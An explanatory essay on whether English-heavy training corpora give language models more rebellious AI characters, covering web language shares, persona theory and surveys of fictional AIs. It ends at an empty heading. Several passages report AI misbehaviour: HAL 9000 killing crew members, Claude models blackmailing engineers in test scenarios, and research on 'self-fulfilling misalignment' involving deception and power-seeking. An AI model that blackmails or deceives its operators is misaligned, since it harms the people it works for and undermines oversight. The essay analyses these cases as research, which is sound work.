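# English-Dominated Training Data and the AI Characters That Language Models Learn From

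## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, most of it from the web. Much of that text is in English. A small part of it is about artificial minds, including novels, film synopses, fan discussions, news stories, and research papers on what AI systems might one day do. Developers later have the model write as an AI, so the text about AIs in its training data could affect how it acts in that role. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article for general readers, raises the worry that stories of robots attacking humanity teach models to misbehave by example.

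If machines more often turn on people in English stories, and more often live alongside them in, say, Japanese stories, then a model trained mostly on English would learn from a lopsided set of AI characters. Whether training on more languages would correct this depends on several separate facts, some of which researchers have measured and some of which they have only assumed.

### How developers make a model

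Developers first collect text, often starting with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, duplication and broken text. They filter it and often add books, computer code and other material. The result is a pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare one splits into several.

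During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token. The training procedure compares that prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the correct token slightly more probable. Repeating this across the corpus produces a base model, which can continue almost any text.

Learning to continue text teaches a model a surprising amount, as *The Persona Selection Model* explains (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The three are researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes some grasp of multiplication. Continuing a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants takes some representation of what each of them wants and knows. The same goes for a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum.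 Marks and colleagues use "persona" for a character that a model learns to simulate in this way and acts as when it produces text.

A base model can already play an assistant to some extent. Researchers give it a transcript in which a helpful "Assistant" answers a person's questions, and the model writes the last answer. One early prompt of this kind placed fourteen sample conversations before the real request. Developers then make the role lasting through post-training, in which they train the model further on many such dialogues so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

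Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the personas a model learned in pretraining. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they leave open whether some of an assistant's behaviour comes from something other than a persona. A shorter companion piece, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, describes assistants as "grown" through training rather than programmed like ordinary software, and treats human-like behaviour as the default result.

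*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much data each stage uses. Its models, small by commercial standards at 6.9 billion parameters, first processed 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then processed another 50 billion tokens, mostly from longer or higher-quality documents, in a stage that developers call midtraining. Post-training used 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens over two passes, which was less than one percent of the tokens processed up to that point. It also used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Volume alone does not settle which stage matters more, since post-training comes last and directly affects how the assistant behaves.

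### Rebels and companions

An AI archetype is a recurring kind of AI character in fiction and other writing. The rebellious archetype is an AI that deceives, resists or turns on the people who made or use it. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a Jupiter-bound spacecraft in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known example. After HAL reports a fault that seems not to exist, two astronauts go where HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. It then kills one of them outside the ship, shuts off life support for the crew members in hibernation, and tries to keep the other astronaut from getting back in.

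The companion archetype is an AI that lives or works with people as a friend, helper or family member. One example is Doraemon, a robot cat from the 22nd century and the title character of a Japanese manga (comic) that began in 1969. He is sent back in time to look after Nobita, a kind but lazy and clumsy schoolboy, by one of Nobita's descendants. Doraemon helps the boy with gadgets from the future, but these often cause trouble, typically because Nobita gets carried away or bullies steal them.

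Some of these characters are hard to classify. In the film *2001*, HAL is a dependable colleague before he kills members of the crew, and in the sequel *2010* he sacrifices himself so that another crew can escape. In the novel of *2001*, he kills because he was given contradictory orders, to report information accurately and to hide the purpose of the mission. A count by character would classify HAL differently from a count by scene. Many other fictional AIs are simply talking equipment and fit neither the rebel nor the companion category.

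Discussions of rebellious machines often use the phrase "Frankenstein complex". Isaac Asimov introduced it in "Little Lost Robot", a story in the March 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster*. In a sentence from the story quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*, one character concedes that another's complex is partly justified. Asimov elsewhere defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", according to an Aberystwyth University page about his views. The complex is therefore something people have. A story can portray this fear while its robots stay loyal, which is close to what Asimov set out to do. From 1939, by his own account, he wrote stories to combat the complex and make robots "the servants, friends and allies of humanity".

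His best-known device for this was the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated explicitly in a 1942 story. A robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. The plots still contained conflict. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, point out that most of the stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* depend on behaviour that the laws alone could not predict.

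The name comes from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. Her creature starts out gentle and becomes violent after his maker and everyone else reject him, but the popular films encourage viewers to see him as evil by nature. Asimov liked to say that the pulp magazines before him had only one robot plot, in which robots destroyed their creator. SF Encyclopedia considers this slightly disingenuous, since Eando Binder's sympathetic "I, Robot" appeared in January 1939 and several earlier tales had also presented robots favourably. English-language fiction has had friendly robots for a long time, so any claim about its rebellious robots has to be about how common they are relative to friendly ones.

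### The argument in five links

The case for worrying about English-dominated training data runs as follows.

1. The text that models train on is mostly English.
2. English text about AI contains more rebellious characters than text in some other languages does.
3. Models therefore meet the rebellious archetype more often than they would in a more evenly multilingual corpus.
4. The AI characters in a model's training text shape how it acts when told that it is an AI.
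5. More multilingual data would change the characters a model draws on, and with them its behaviour.

Researchers can test whether training text is mostly English by running a language-identification program on each page and adding up the labels. Counting documents and counting tokens can give different results, because a long document contains more tokens than a short one. The software that splits text into tokens also tends to cut other languages into smaller pieces than English, which inflates their token counts. The claim would be wrong if the mixtures developers use were far less English than the web pages they start from, but many developers do not publish those mixtures.

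A popular form of the claim about rebellious characters is much older than the current models. New Savanna (2022), a blog, quotes an essay by Joi Ito under the title "Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not". Ito recalls growing up on anime about humans merging with machines, and notes that the Japanese city of Niiza entered the cartoon robot Astro Boy in its register of residents. He concedes that the West has also had friendly robots, such as R2-D2. His essay is personal testimony about attitudes, and its examples are characters he happened to remember.

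A proper test would sample AI characters from each language by the same rule and have readers classify them by the same definitions. It would be evidence against the claim if the share of rebels were about equal across languages, or if the difference disappeared once obscure works were included with the famous ones. A difference between English and Japanese would also not be evidence about Arabic or German. A survey of films and novels would cover only part of AI discourse, which means all text about AI systems, including news, research and forum posts.

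If English dominates the corpus and has more rebels, greater exposure to rebels does not necessarily follow, because languages may differ in how much they discuss AI. In an invented corpus that is 90 percent English and 10 percent Japanese, the two languages would supply roughly equal amounts of writing about robots if robots came up ten times as often in the Japanese text. The medium also matters, because *Doraemon* is a drawn comic and *2001* is a film, so a text corpus holds them mainly as synopses, transcripts, reviews and fan talk. The direct test is to search a real corpus, classify the passages about AI, and see whether the proportion of rebels changes with the language mix.

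The claim about behaviour has the most developed theory behind it. Marks and colleagues reason that a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and so draws on the AI archetypes in its pretraining corpus. They name the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models. Tice and colleagues use a more exact term, the "alignment prior", for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when told to act as a particular persona. "Aligned" behaviour is roughly what the developers intend, and "misaligned" behaviour includes deception and seizing power. They use "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where misaligned AIs in the training data lead to a less aligned model.

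In a good test, researchers train several models identically except for the text about AI in their training data, tell each model that it is an AI assistant, and compare what the models choose to do. They then have to repeat the comparison after post-training, because a difference that disappeared at that stage would matter little to people who use finished assistants.

A resemblance between a misbehaving assistant and HAL is much weaker evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with three possible explanations for why Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spilled over from training meant to build other skills, or safety training might have left gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third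 explanation and think science fiction is the most likely source of the model's expectations about AIs, but under either of the other two, the model would have resorted to blackmail even if fiction had not influenced it.

The proposal to add multilingual data is the hardest part of the argument to establish, and it could fail even if the earlier claims are true. Testing it requires training matched models on different mixtures of languages, with the same total amount of text and the same post-training, and then observing how each model behaves as an AI in more than one language. The added text might contain few AI characters, or mostly translations of the same English stories. New characters might affect the model only when it writes in their language, unless there is cross-lingual transfer, which means that the model uses in one language what it learned from text in another. Transfer can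 also work against the proposal by carrying archetypes from English text into the model's answers in Japanese. A developer who wants more companions in the corpus also has an easier option, which is to add companion stories in English. Evidence that stories about AI shape behaviour supports both approaches equally.

### Why a language is not a culture

People writing on this subject easily confuse "English text" with "Western attitudes". Corpus counts are about languages, while claims like Ito's are about cultures, and a text's language does not determine which culture it discusses. Japanese web pages discuss Hollywood films, English ones discuss manga, and *Doraemon* has an official English edition. The rebellious archetype is not exclusive to English either. Osawa and colleagues trace the theme through the golems of Jewish folklore, which often break free of human control, and through Karel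 Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a Czech play about artificial workers who revolt.

Their own study is a fair example of the difficulty. They consulted seven members of Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, whose specialties cover foreign as well as Japanese works, to choose its fictional AIs, and then published the results in English. A language-identification program would classify the paper as English, even though the experts were Japanese and the fictional AIs were international.

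Even a corpus labeled as one language can contain a substantial amount of another. In *Pretraining a Japanese-Only Large Language Model for Studying Second Language Acquisition*, Matta, Huang and colleagues wanted a model that had seen no English, to approximate a native Japanese speaker who has yet to learn a second language. They found substantial incidental English in Japanese web corpora and had to build a strict filter to keep it out.

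*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) measured how far language and place diverge. The researchers used a language model to label about 860,000 documents in 80 languages for cultural content and for the place each concerned. The documents came from CulturaX, a large multilingual collection of web text. The table gives the three most frequent places for six languages, as shares of the cultural documents that had a location label.

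| Language of the text | Places it most often describes |
|---|---|
| English | United States 18%, India 8%, United Kingdom 4% |
| Arabic | Egypt 19%, Saudi Arabia 11%, Morocco 6% |
| Spanish | Spain 32%, Mexico 13%, Argentina 13% |
| German | Germany 63%, Austria 9%, Switzerland 6% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74%, Portugal 11%, United States 1% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73%, Turkey 3%, Eritrea 2% |

A document's language is a tolerable guide to the country it is about for Amharic or Portuguese, but a poor one for English. The United States accounts for less than a fifth of the located cultural documents, and adding India, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada brings the total to only about 39 percent. The labels record where a document's subject matter lies, not its author's attitudes, so an American's travel diary from Delhi counts as India. They also don't cover AI characters.

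A model's skill in a language is also a separate matter. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compares how well models handle several languages with how closely their answers match the values of the people who speak them, and concludes that improving language skill does not automatically improve the match. A developer could therefore add enough Japanese text for a model to write excellent Japanese and still not know whether its portrayal of robots draws more on *Doraemon* or on Japanese reviews of *The Terminator*.

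## How much of the training text is English

About 41 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, the archive that most large corpora start from, are in English. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) gives this rounded figure for the latest crawl in June. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists more exact shares for a March crawl: English 41.1 percent, German 6.0, Japanese 5.7, Chinese 5.0, Spanish 4.7 and French 4.6. Arabic, with some 370 million speakers, has 0.65 percent. The English share seems to change slowly, since *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) used a figure of 42.1 percent a few months earlier.

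Even a small share of this archive is a lot of text. The August crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). If the March percentages still held, about 880 million of those pages would be in English and 120 million in Japanese.

Common Crawl calculates its official language shares by running each HTML page through Compact Language Detector 2, a program that recognizes 160 languages. The program can report up to three languages per page, but the published shares count only the first.

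### Why other counts of the web disagree

Of two other widely cited counts, one is well above this figure and the other well below it. W3Techs, a company that surveys the technologies websites use, had English at 49.5 percent in mid-August (*Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026). The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI), a civil society organization that has studied the subject since the 1990s, estimates 20.1 percent (*WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, 2026).

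| Count | Unit | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, March 2026 | pages in one crawl | 41.1% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| W3Techs, August 2026 | websites | 49.5% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| OBDILCI, April 2026, whole web | pages (modeled) | 20.1% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| OBDILCI, April 2026, top million sites | pages | 21.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

Much of the gap between the W3Techs and OBDILCI figures comes from the unit of measurement. According to its *Technologies Overview*, W3Techs counts websites rather than pages, so a blog with twelve posts counts the same as an encyclopedia. W3Techs also appears to assign each site a single language, since its August percentages add up to just under 100 and would total more if multilingual sites appeared under each of their languages.

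OBDILCI argues that assigning each website a single language inflates English's share, because many sites in other languages also have an English version. The illustration on OBDILCI's *MAIN Project* page has five websites with a total of 62 pages, of which 25, or 40 percent, are in English. Three of the five sites have some English, and two of those also have pages in other languages. If each site were assigned one language, with English chosen wherever it was available, English's share would be 60 percent.

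The proposed correction divides the inflated share by the average number of language versions per site. The five sites have eight versions in total, an average of 1.6 each, so the 60 percent share becomes 37.5 percent, which is close to the true figure. For the real web, OBDILCI estimated about two versions per popular site, which reduces W3Techs' 50 percent to 25 percent.

This correction is rough. OBDILCI now estimates that the million most visited sites average three language versions per site. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) puts English at 47.8 percent of the top million sites, so the corrected share would be about 16 percent. But OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) reports 22 percent, found by running OBDILCI's own language detector on a list of the million most visited sites. The two organizations also disagree about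 what W3Techs samples. OBDILCI writes that W3Techs samples only the top million sites, while W3Techs describes its sample as many millions and says it uses popularity lists only for its ranking reports.

OBDILCI's figure for the whole web comes from a model, which Pimienta (2022) describes in *Resource*. The model averages five indicators for each language: its share of the world's internet users, its share of traffic, its use in online applications, its support in interfaces and translation programs, and how digitally developed its speakers' countries are. In 2022 English had 14.8 percent of connected speakers, including second-language speakers, and its five indicators averaged 19.6 percent. The underlying assumption is that the supply of pages in a language roughly follows the number of people online who speak it. On its *MAIN PROJECT* page, OBDILCI concedes that the result "cannot really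 be considered as a measurement" and estimates a margin of error of 20 percent either way.

That assumption matters most for Chinese, which makes up 19 percent of the whole web in the model but under 3 percent of the top million sites in OBDILCI's own count. Popular sites may well not represent the rest of the web, but the 19 percent figure is based mainly on the number of Chinese speakers, and nobody has confirmed it with a transparent page count. The closest is a 2023 count by Netsweeper, a web-filtering company, which reported that 26.3 percent of 12 billion pages were in English and 19.8 percent in Chinese but has not explained how it chose the pages.

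Common Crawl counts pages, which avoids the problem of giving each site one language, but its English share is still about twice OBDILCI's. If OBDILCI is roughly right about the web, the crawler must collect English pages disproportionately. One possible reason is that it prioritizes addresses near the center of the web's network of links, where English sites may be overrepresented. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to suggest sites. For language models, the English share of the crawl matters more than that of the web, because a model can't learn from a page that no crawler has collected.

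### From the crawl to the corpus

Few developers train on the raw crawl. Common Crawl's *About* page cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that at least 64 percent were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Several filtering steps can raise the share of English.

Developers usually identify the language of each page early in processing and choose which languages to keep. In *about language distribution*, Leon-Leee asked the makers of one corpus which languages it contained, and they replied that the part from Common Crawl was English only. They had kept a page if a program called fastText ranked English first with a score of at least 0.65, and discarded the rest unprocessed. A rule like this raises the English share of the crawled text from about 41 percent to nearly 100 percent. DCLM, a large 2024 corpus that researchers built to compare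 filtering methods, is also English-only. Developers can instead use a multilingual corpus such as Google's MADLAD-400, which contains 3 trillion tokens in more than 400 languages.

Mistakes by the labeling programs are a much smaller factor, at least for English. *Infini-News* (2026) is a collection of 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, labeled by language with two different programs. One labeled 506.8 million articles as English and the other 521.3 million, a difference of about 3 percent. The language mix also depends on the kind of writing. English makes up about 37 percent of these news articles, a little less than its share of the general crawl, but Japanese makes up only 1.3 percent, less than a quarter of its share there. An estimate of how much Japanese news about AI a model had read would probably be too high if it were based on the general crawl.

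Quality filters then remove spam and text that looks uninformative. DCLM used a small classifier trained to recognize pages that resemble good answers to instructions, or popular replies from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and kept roughly the top-scoring tenth of pages. If a corpus is already all English, such a filter can't change the share of English, only which English pages remain.

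In a multilingual corpus, the effect depends on how many pages pass in each language. If a fraction *E* of the pages is English, and a filter keeps a fraction *p* of the English pages and *q* of the others, the new English share is

*Ep* / (*Ep* + (1 − *E*)*q*).

A filter that passed English pages twice as often as others would raise the English share of pages from 41 to 58 percent. This could easily happen by accident if the developers tuned the filter on English examples. A filter that ranked pages only against others in the same language, and kept the same fraction of pages in each language, would leave that share unchanged.

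Measuring in tokens instead of pages can change the figures again. *RefinedGAW* (2026) is a corpus of German academic websites. German and English together make up 76 percent of its HTML documents but only 65 percent of the tokens in them, because some of the smaller language groups contain very long texts. Latin, for example, makes up 0.3 percent of the documents and 4.3 percent of the tokens. In the corpus's PDF files, German and English have a slightly larger share of the tokens than of the documents. There is no general rule for converting document shares into token shares, so a corpus that is "90 percent English" by one measure may be noticeably more or less English by the other.

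Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to use and how often to repeat it. English is the easy choice because so much of the data others have already prepared is in English. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, English-only datasets account for 57.4 percent of the volume and 79.4 percent of all downloads to date, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Japanese has 3.1 percent of the volume and 2.0 percent of the downloads. Downloads only roughly indicate what ends up in a model, since a student's download counts the same as a large company's. In the 30 days before the researchers collected their data in late 2025, the English-only share of downloads was lower, at 67.6 percent, and the share for multilingual datasets that include English had risen from 11.8 to 20.1 percent.

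### Estimating the mix from what models write

Most developers do not publish the final mix of languages in their training data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from the models' output. They gave each base model only the marker for the start of a text, had it write 1,000 tokens, and repeated this 100,000 times. With no prompt to steer it, a base model should begin a text in Japanese about as often as Japanese texts came up in its training. The researchers sampled directly from the model's probabilities so that unlikely continuations, including rare languages, could still appear. They then labeled the language of each sequence with fastText and used the percentages to estimate the mix in the pretraining corpus.

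For comparison, they applied the same program to 100,000 Common Crawl documents. The table shows their estimates for three languages and the size of the model they sampled.

| Corpus or model | Model size (parameters) | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | n/a | 43.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 billion | 92.3% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 4 billion | 74.9% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
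| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 4 billion | 73.4% | 0.4% | 22.8% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese research group) | 1.8 billion | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0.1% |

The Common Crawl row differs a little from the official shares, partly because Takase and Honda used only documents longer than 1,000 characters. Japanese and Chinese need fewer characters than English to say the same thing, so this cutoff probably removed a larger share of Japanese and Chinese pages than of English ones.

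All four models have a higher estimated share of English than the Common Crawl sample, even the one that a Japanese group built to be good at Japanese. Sarashina 2.2, another Japanese model, has an estimated 73.7 percent English and 21.3 percent Japanese. Most other languages have smaller shares than in the crawl. Russian makes up 9.8 percent of the Common Crawl sample but only 0.4 percent of Llama 3.1's output and 1.3 percent of Gemma 3's. Among the ten languages the researchers list separately, only English, the developer's home language and, in Gemma 3, Spanish have larger shares than in the crawl.

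To go from 43 to 92 percent English through selection alone, a developer would have to keep English pages at about sixteen times the rate of other pages, by the formula above. But developers also add books, papers and code, much of it in English. Models that were not built for Japanese have a smaller share of it in their training data than the crawl does. Qwen 3's data has more than five times the crawl's share of Chinese but only a tenth of the crawl's share of Japanese. If Japanese text does contain friendlier AI characters, they are rarer in the training data of general-purpose models than the web alone would suggest, and some of the Japanese text is translated from English.

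The exact percentages may be less reliable. The researchers tested their method mainly on Llama 2, an older Meta model whose language shares are public. They compared the real and estimated shares using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the fraction of language pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.80 for the 13-billion one, so (ignoring ties) the lists agreed on the order of about nine pairs in ten. Two more runs with the larger version, using different random seeds, gave 0.70 and 0.71.

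This is good evidence that the method gets the order of languages about right, but weak evidence about their shares, because a rank correlation ignores sizes. An estimate that doubled the share of every language except English would score the same, as long as English stayed first. The researchers also tested the method on two LLM-jp models and OLMo, an American open model, using samples from the corpora their developers have released. The LLM-jp models scored 0.61 and 0.63, and OLMo scored 0.71. The researchers suspect that the LLM-jp scores are lower because they could only approximate how the developers had mixed the parts of that corpus.

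Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models describes the final training mix, measured in tokens, as about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. The multilingual share provides a rough check on Takase and Honda's estimate for Llama 3.1, which leaves a similar 7.7 percent for all languages other than English.

The same breakdown suggests that 92 percent is too high for English prose. FastText has no label for programming languages, so it assigns code to a human language, probably English in most cases. If the general-knowledge half of Meta's mix is nearly all English, English makes up about 86 percent of the text that is neither code nor mathematics. This is arguably the better number for AI characters, since few of them appear in code.

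Another limitation is that the researchers estimated the mixtures from small models. A developer may train the larger models in a family on more data or a different mix. Takase and Honda also ran the test on further-trained versions of Llama 2, and the correlation with the original corpus dropped to 0.62 and 0.60, so they used only base models for their estimates.

The researchers found some indirect support for their estimates of the training mixtures by having models reason in English, Chinese or Japanese before answering grade-school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Llama 3.1 averaged 66 percent correct when reasoning in English, 55 percent in Chinese and 51 percent in Japanese. Qwen 2.5 did slightly better in Chinese than in English, and a later LLM-jp model did best in Japanese. These results fit the estimates, though Sarashina 2.2 did better in English than in Japanese, and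 a model's reasoning also depends on its later training.

A language can make up a small share of the training data and still contribute a large amount of text. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1 trained on 274 billion tokens of Japanese, although Japanese was under 2 percent of its corpus. That is more than half the size of the 500-billion-token web corpus that Tice and colleagues used for their models, and almost a third of the estimated 911 billion Japanese tokens behind the 13-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3.1. A model like Llama 3.1 was therefore probably trained on a lot of text about *Doraemon* in both Japanese and English, so the argument about English-dominated data has to rest on each language's share of the text rather than the amount.

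### What developers disclose

Some of the most exact disclosures are older ones. OpenAI reported in 2020 that 93 percent of the training text for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, was English by word count. In 2023 Meta reported that Llama 2's training text was 89.7 percent English, with no other language above 0.2 percent. About 8.4 percent was in an "unknown" category that included program code. English made up about 98 percent of the text whose language Meta could identify.

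Developers of more recent open models tend to advertise how many languages a model covers. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen 3 gives 36 trillion training tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and Google's report on Gemma 3 mentions an increase in multilingual data, but Takase and Honda point out that neither company's reports give detailed statistics on the mix. The number of languages is a poor guide to how much of the data is in each one. Qwen 3 covers far more languages than its predecessor, Qwen 2.5, but its estimated English share is only a little lower, at 73.4 percent instead of 77.7. The Chinese share rose from 16.2 to 22.8 percent, while the Japanese share fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent.

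Apertus, a language model that a group of Swiss universities released in 2025, is an exception. Its developers published the training data, about 40 percent of which is in languages other than English, with more than 1,800 of them represented. That is five times the multilingual share Meta reported for Llama 3, so developers can build a much less English corpus if they want to. The non-English share is still lower than in Common Crawl, where it is close to 60 percent.

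The companies behind the most widely used assistants disclose less. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe how it built the model's training dataset, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's documentation for Claude lists broad kinds of sources, such as public web pages and licensed data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published what percentage of the training data is in each language for their current GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

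Takase and Honda's method is hard to apply to these companies' models because it requires a base model that will generate text without a prompt, and customers normally get only the finished assistant. Outsiders therefore don't know how much of the training corpus was English for the Claude models whose blackmail attempts Kutasov and colleagues traced to pretraining. The open models suggest that it was well over half, but they vary so widely that there is little basis for a more precise guess.

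## How AI characters differ between English and other fiction

No published count appears to show whether rebellious AIs are more common in English fiction than in Japanese, Chinese or other fiction. Researchers have counted fictional AIs for other purposes, such as advising engineers on how to explain their work to the public. Their samples can at least be used to test the popular belief that machines are hostile in Western fiction and friendly in Japanese fiction.

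### A sample that is half Japanese

The best-balanced sample comes from Osawa and colleagues, whose experts chose works from both Japan and abroad. Of their 115 fictional AIs, 55 first appeared in Japan, 52 in the United States, three in the United Kingdom, two in Poland, one in the Czech Republic and two in several countries at once. The list runs from a 1912 story by the Czech writer Jaroslav Hašek to a 2019 Japanese story about an AI controlled by slime mold. Of the AIs, 93 came from novels, 12 from comics, seven from films and three from plays.

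Two experts rated each AI on traits such as friendliness to humans, consciousness and language ability, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance, with a maximum of 1). A clustering procedure then sorted AIs with similar ratings into four groups, which the researchers named.

| Cluster | Number of AIs | Average friendliness | Examples |
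|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy, several robots in *I, Robot* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet in *The Terminator*, Lacia in *Beatless* |
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | KEIGI-1 in *Inter Ice Age 4* |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000, the combat aircraft Yukikaze |

The cluster names describe an AI's form and function and have little to do with its loyalty, so the cluster sizes don't show how many AIs are rebels and how many are companions. HAL counts as a "buddy" because he is a ship's computer who works alongside a crew. Skynet, a military network that tries to exterminate humanity, belongs to a cluster with an average friendliness of 0.82. The buddies have the lowest average friendliness of any cluster, perhaps because their most common job is military, while the human-type AIs most often do housework.

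The friendliness scores are more relevant. They average about 0.73 across the whole sample when weighted by cluster size, so the fictional AIs these experts consider important are fairly friendly overall. The averages also limit how much the two countries' AIs could differ. Even if all 55 Japanese AIs had the top score, the other 60 would average about 0.49, close to the middle of the scale. The real difference is presumably much smaller, and either country's AIs could be the friendlier ones.

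Osawa and colleagues recorded where each AI first appeared but did not compare friendliness by country. The comparison would take a few minutes with their dataset, which they share only on request. Given the spread of the scores, a gap in friendliness of more than about 0.13 between the Japanese and American AIs, roughly half a step on the scale, would be statistically significant.

Such a comparison would still be limited by how the experts chose the AIs. They looked for works that had a large social impact or were unusual, and tried to cover many periods and media. When several AIs were alike, they kept only the original, and when a work had several AIs, they kept the most distinctive. This is a sensible way to catalogue ideas, but it hides how often an idea recurs. For example, the experts would count the Terminator once even if a hundred imitations of it added a lot of text to a training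 corpus.

The Japanese experts also presumably knew minor Japanese works better than minor American ones, and the American works that reach Japan may not be typical of American fiction. The researchers acknowledge a bias towards Japan and the United States and warn that some results may reflect a Japanese cultural background.

### Counts of films and television

In 2018 the designer Chris Noessel surveyed 120 films and television shows about AI for *Untold AI*, a series of blog posts on Sci-fi Interfaces. He rated each one's portrayal of AI from -2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The first *Terminator* film gets -2, because nothing in it balances the evil machines. The *Transformers* series gets 0, since it has both good and bad robots. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* gets 2 for Data, an android officer who wants to become more human, even though Data has a malicious twin.

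The average across all 120 works is only slightly negative. It started very low with Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), in which a robot impersonates a woman and incites workers to riot. The friendly robots of 1950s films such as *Forbidden Planet* then raised it, and it has since settled near neutral. American companies helped make 103 of the works, so the sample is mostly American screen fiction, and it does not support the idea that such fiction is overwhelmingly hostile to AI.

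Noessel gives no average tone by country. Only 17 of the works had no American producer, so averages for other countries would mean little. He also assigned countries by where the production companies were based, which makes *Blade Runner 2049* the only Hungarian entry, though few viewers would consider it an example of how Hungarians view robots.

India produces nearly three times as many films as the United States, but only four works in the survey are Indian. Noessel suggests that Indian filmmakers are less interested in AI. But he concedes that his survey and the film databases he used probably favour English-language works, which may be a simpler explanation. He also rated every work himself and gave even long series a single score.

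He suggests that there may be too many AI villains on screen because audiences can enjoy hating a machine without condemning any nation or ideology. This should appeal to studios in Tokyo or Mumbai as much as in Hollywood, so it doesn't explain why one country would have more AI villains than another.

In a later study, *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) analyzed a larger amount of text. They searched the Internet Movie Database for keywords related to robots and AI, found 113 films, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. They ran these through Alceste, a program that splits text into short passages and groups those whose words tend to occur together. It sorted 73 percent of the passages into six classes, which the researchers named.

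| Class | Share of classified text | Typical films |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.1% | the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22.1% | the *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.8% | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14.0% | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
| Rule | 11.8% | the *Matrix* trilogy |
| Institution | 8.3% | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *WarGames* |

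The percentages are shares of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. The classes also reflect vocabulary rather than behaviour. Words such as "door", "shoot" and "gun" mark the antagonist class, while "ship", "rebel" and "imperial" mark the support class, so the program has largely separated gunfights from space battles. The percentages therefore don't establish that film AIs are antagonists a little more often than they are helpers.

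One example that Peiro and colleagues print for the antagonist class comes from *Terminator 2*, where a Terminator pushes a boy to safety and shoots at the machine hunting him. Their example from *2001*, in the institution class, describes HAL wishing an astronaut a happy birthday and beating him at chess. A reader looking for rebels and companions would classify the Terminator as a companion and might well classify HAL as one too.

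Peiro and colleagues recorded each film's nationality, based mainly on its director, but don't report how friendly the AIs are by country. Six of the 113 films have Japanese directors, among them *Castle in the Sky* and *Summer Wars*, and none has a Chinese, Korean or Indian one. The researchers note that American productions take 69 percent of the European market, while Chinese and Indian films circulate mostly at home despite huge ticket sales. An English-language database is likely to miss many such films. People may still have written a lot about them in Chinese, Hindi or Tamil, in reviews and fan discussions that an English keyword search would miss.

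### The case for friendlier Japanese robots

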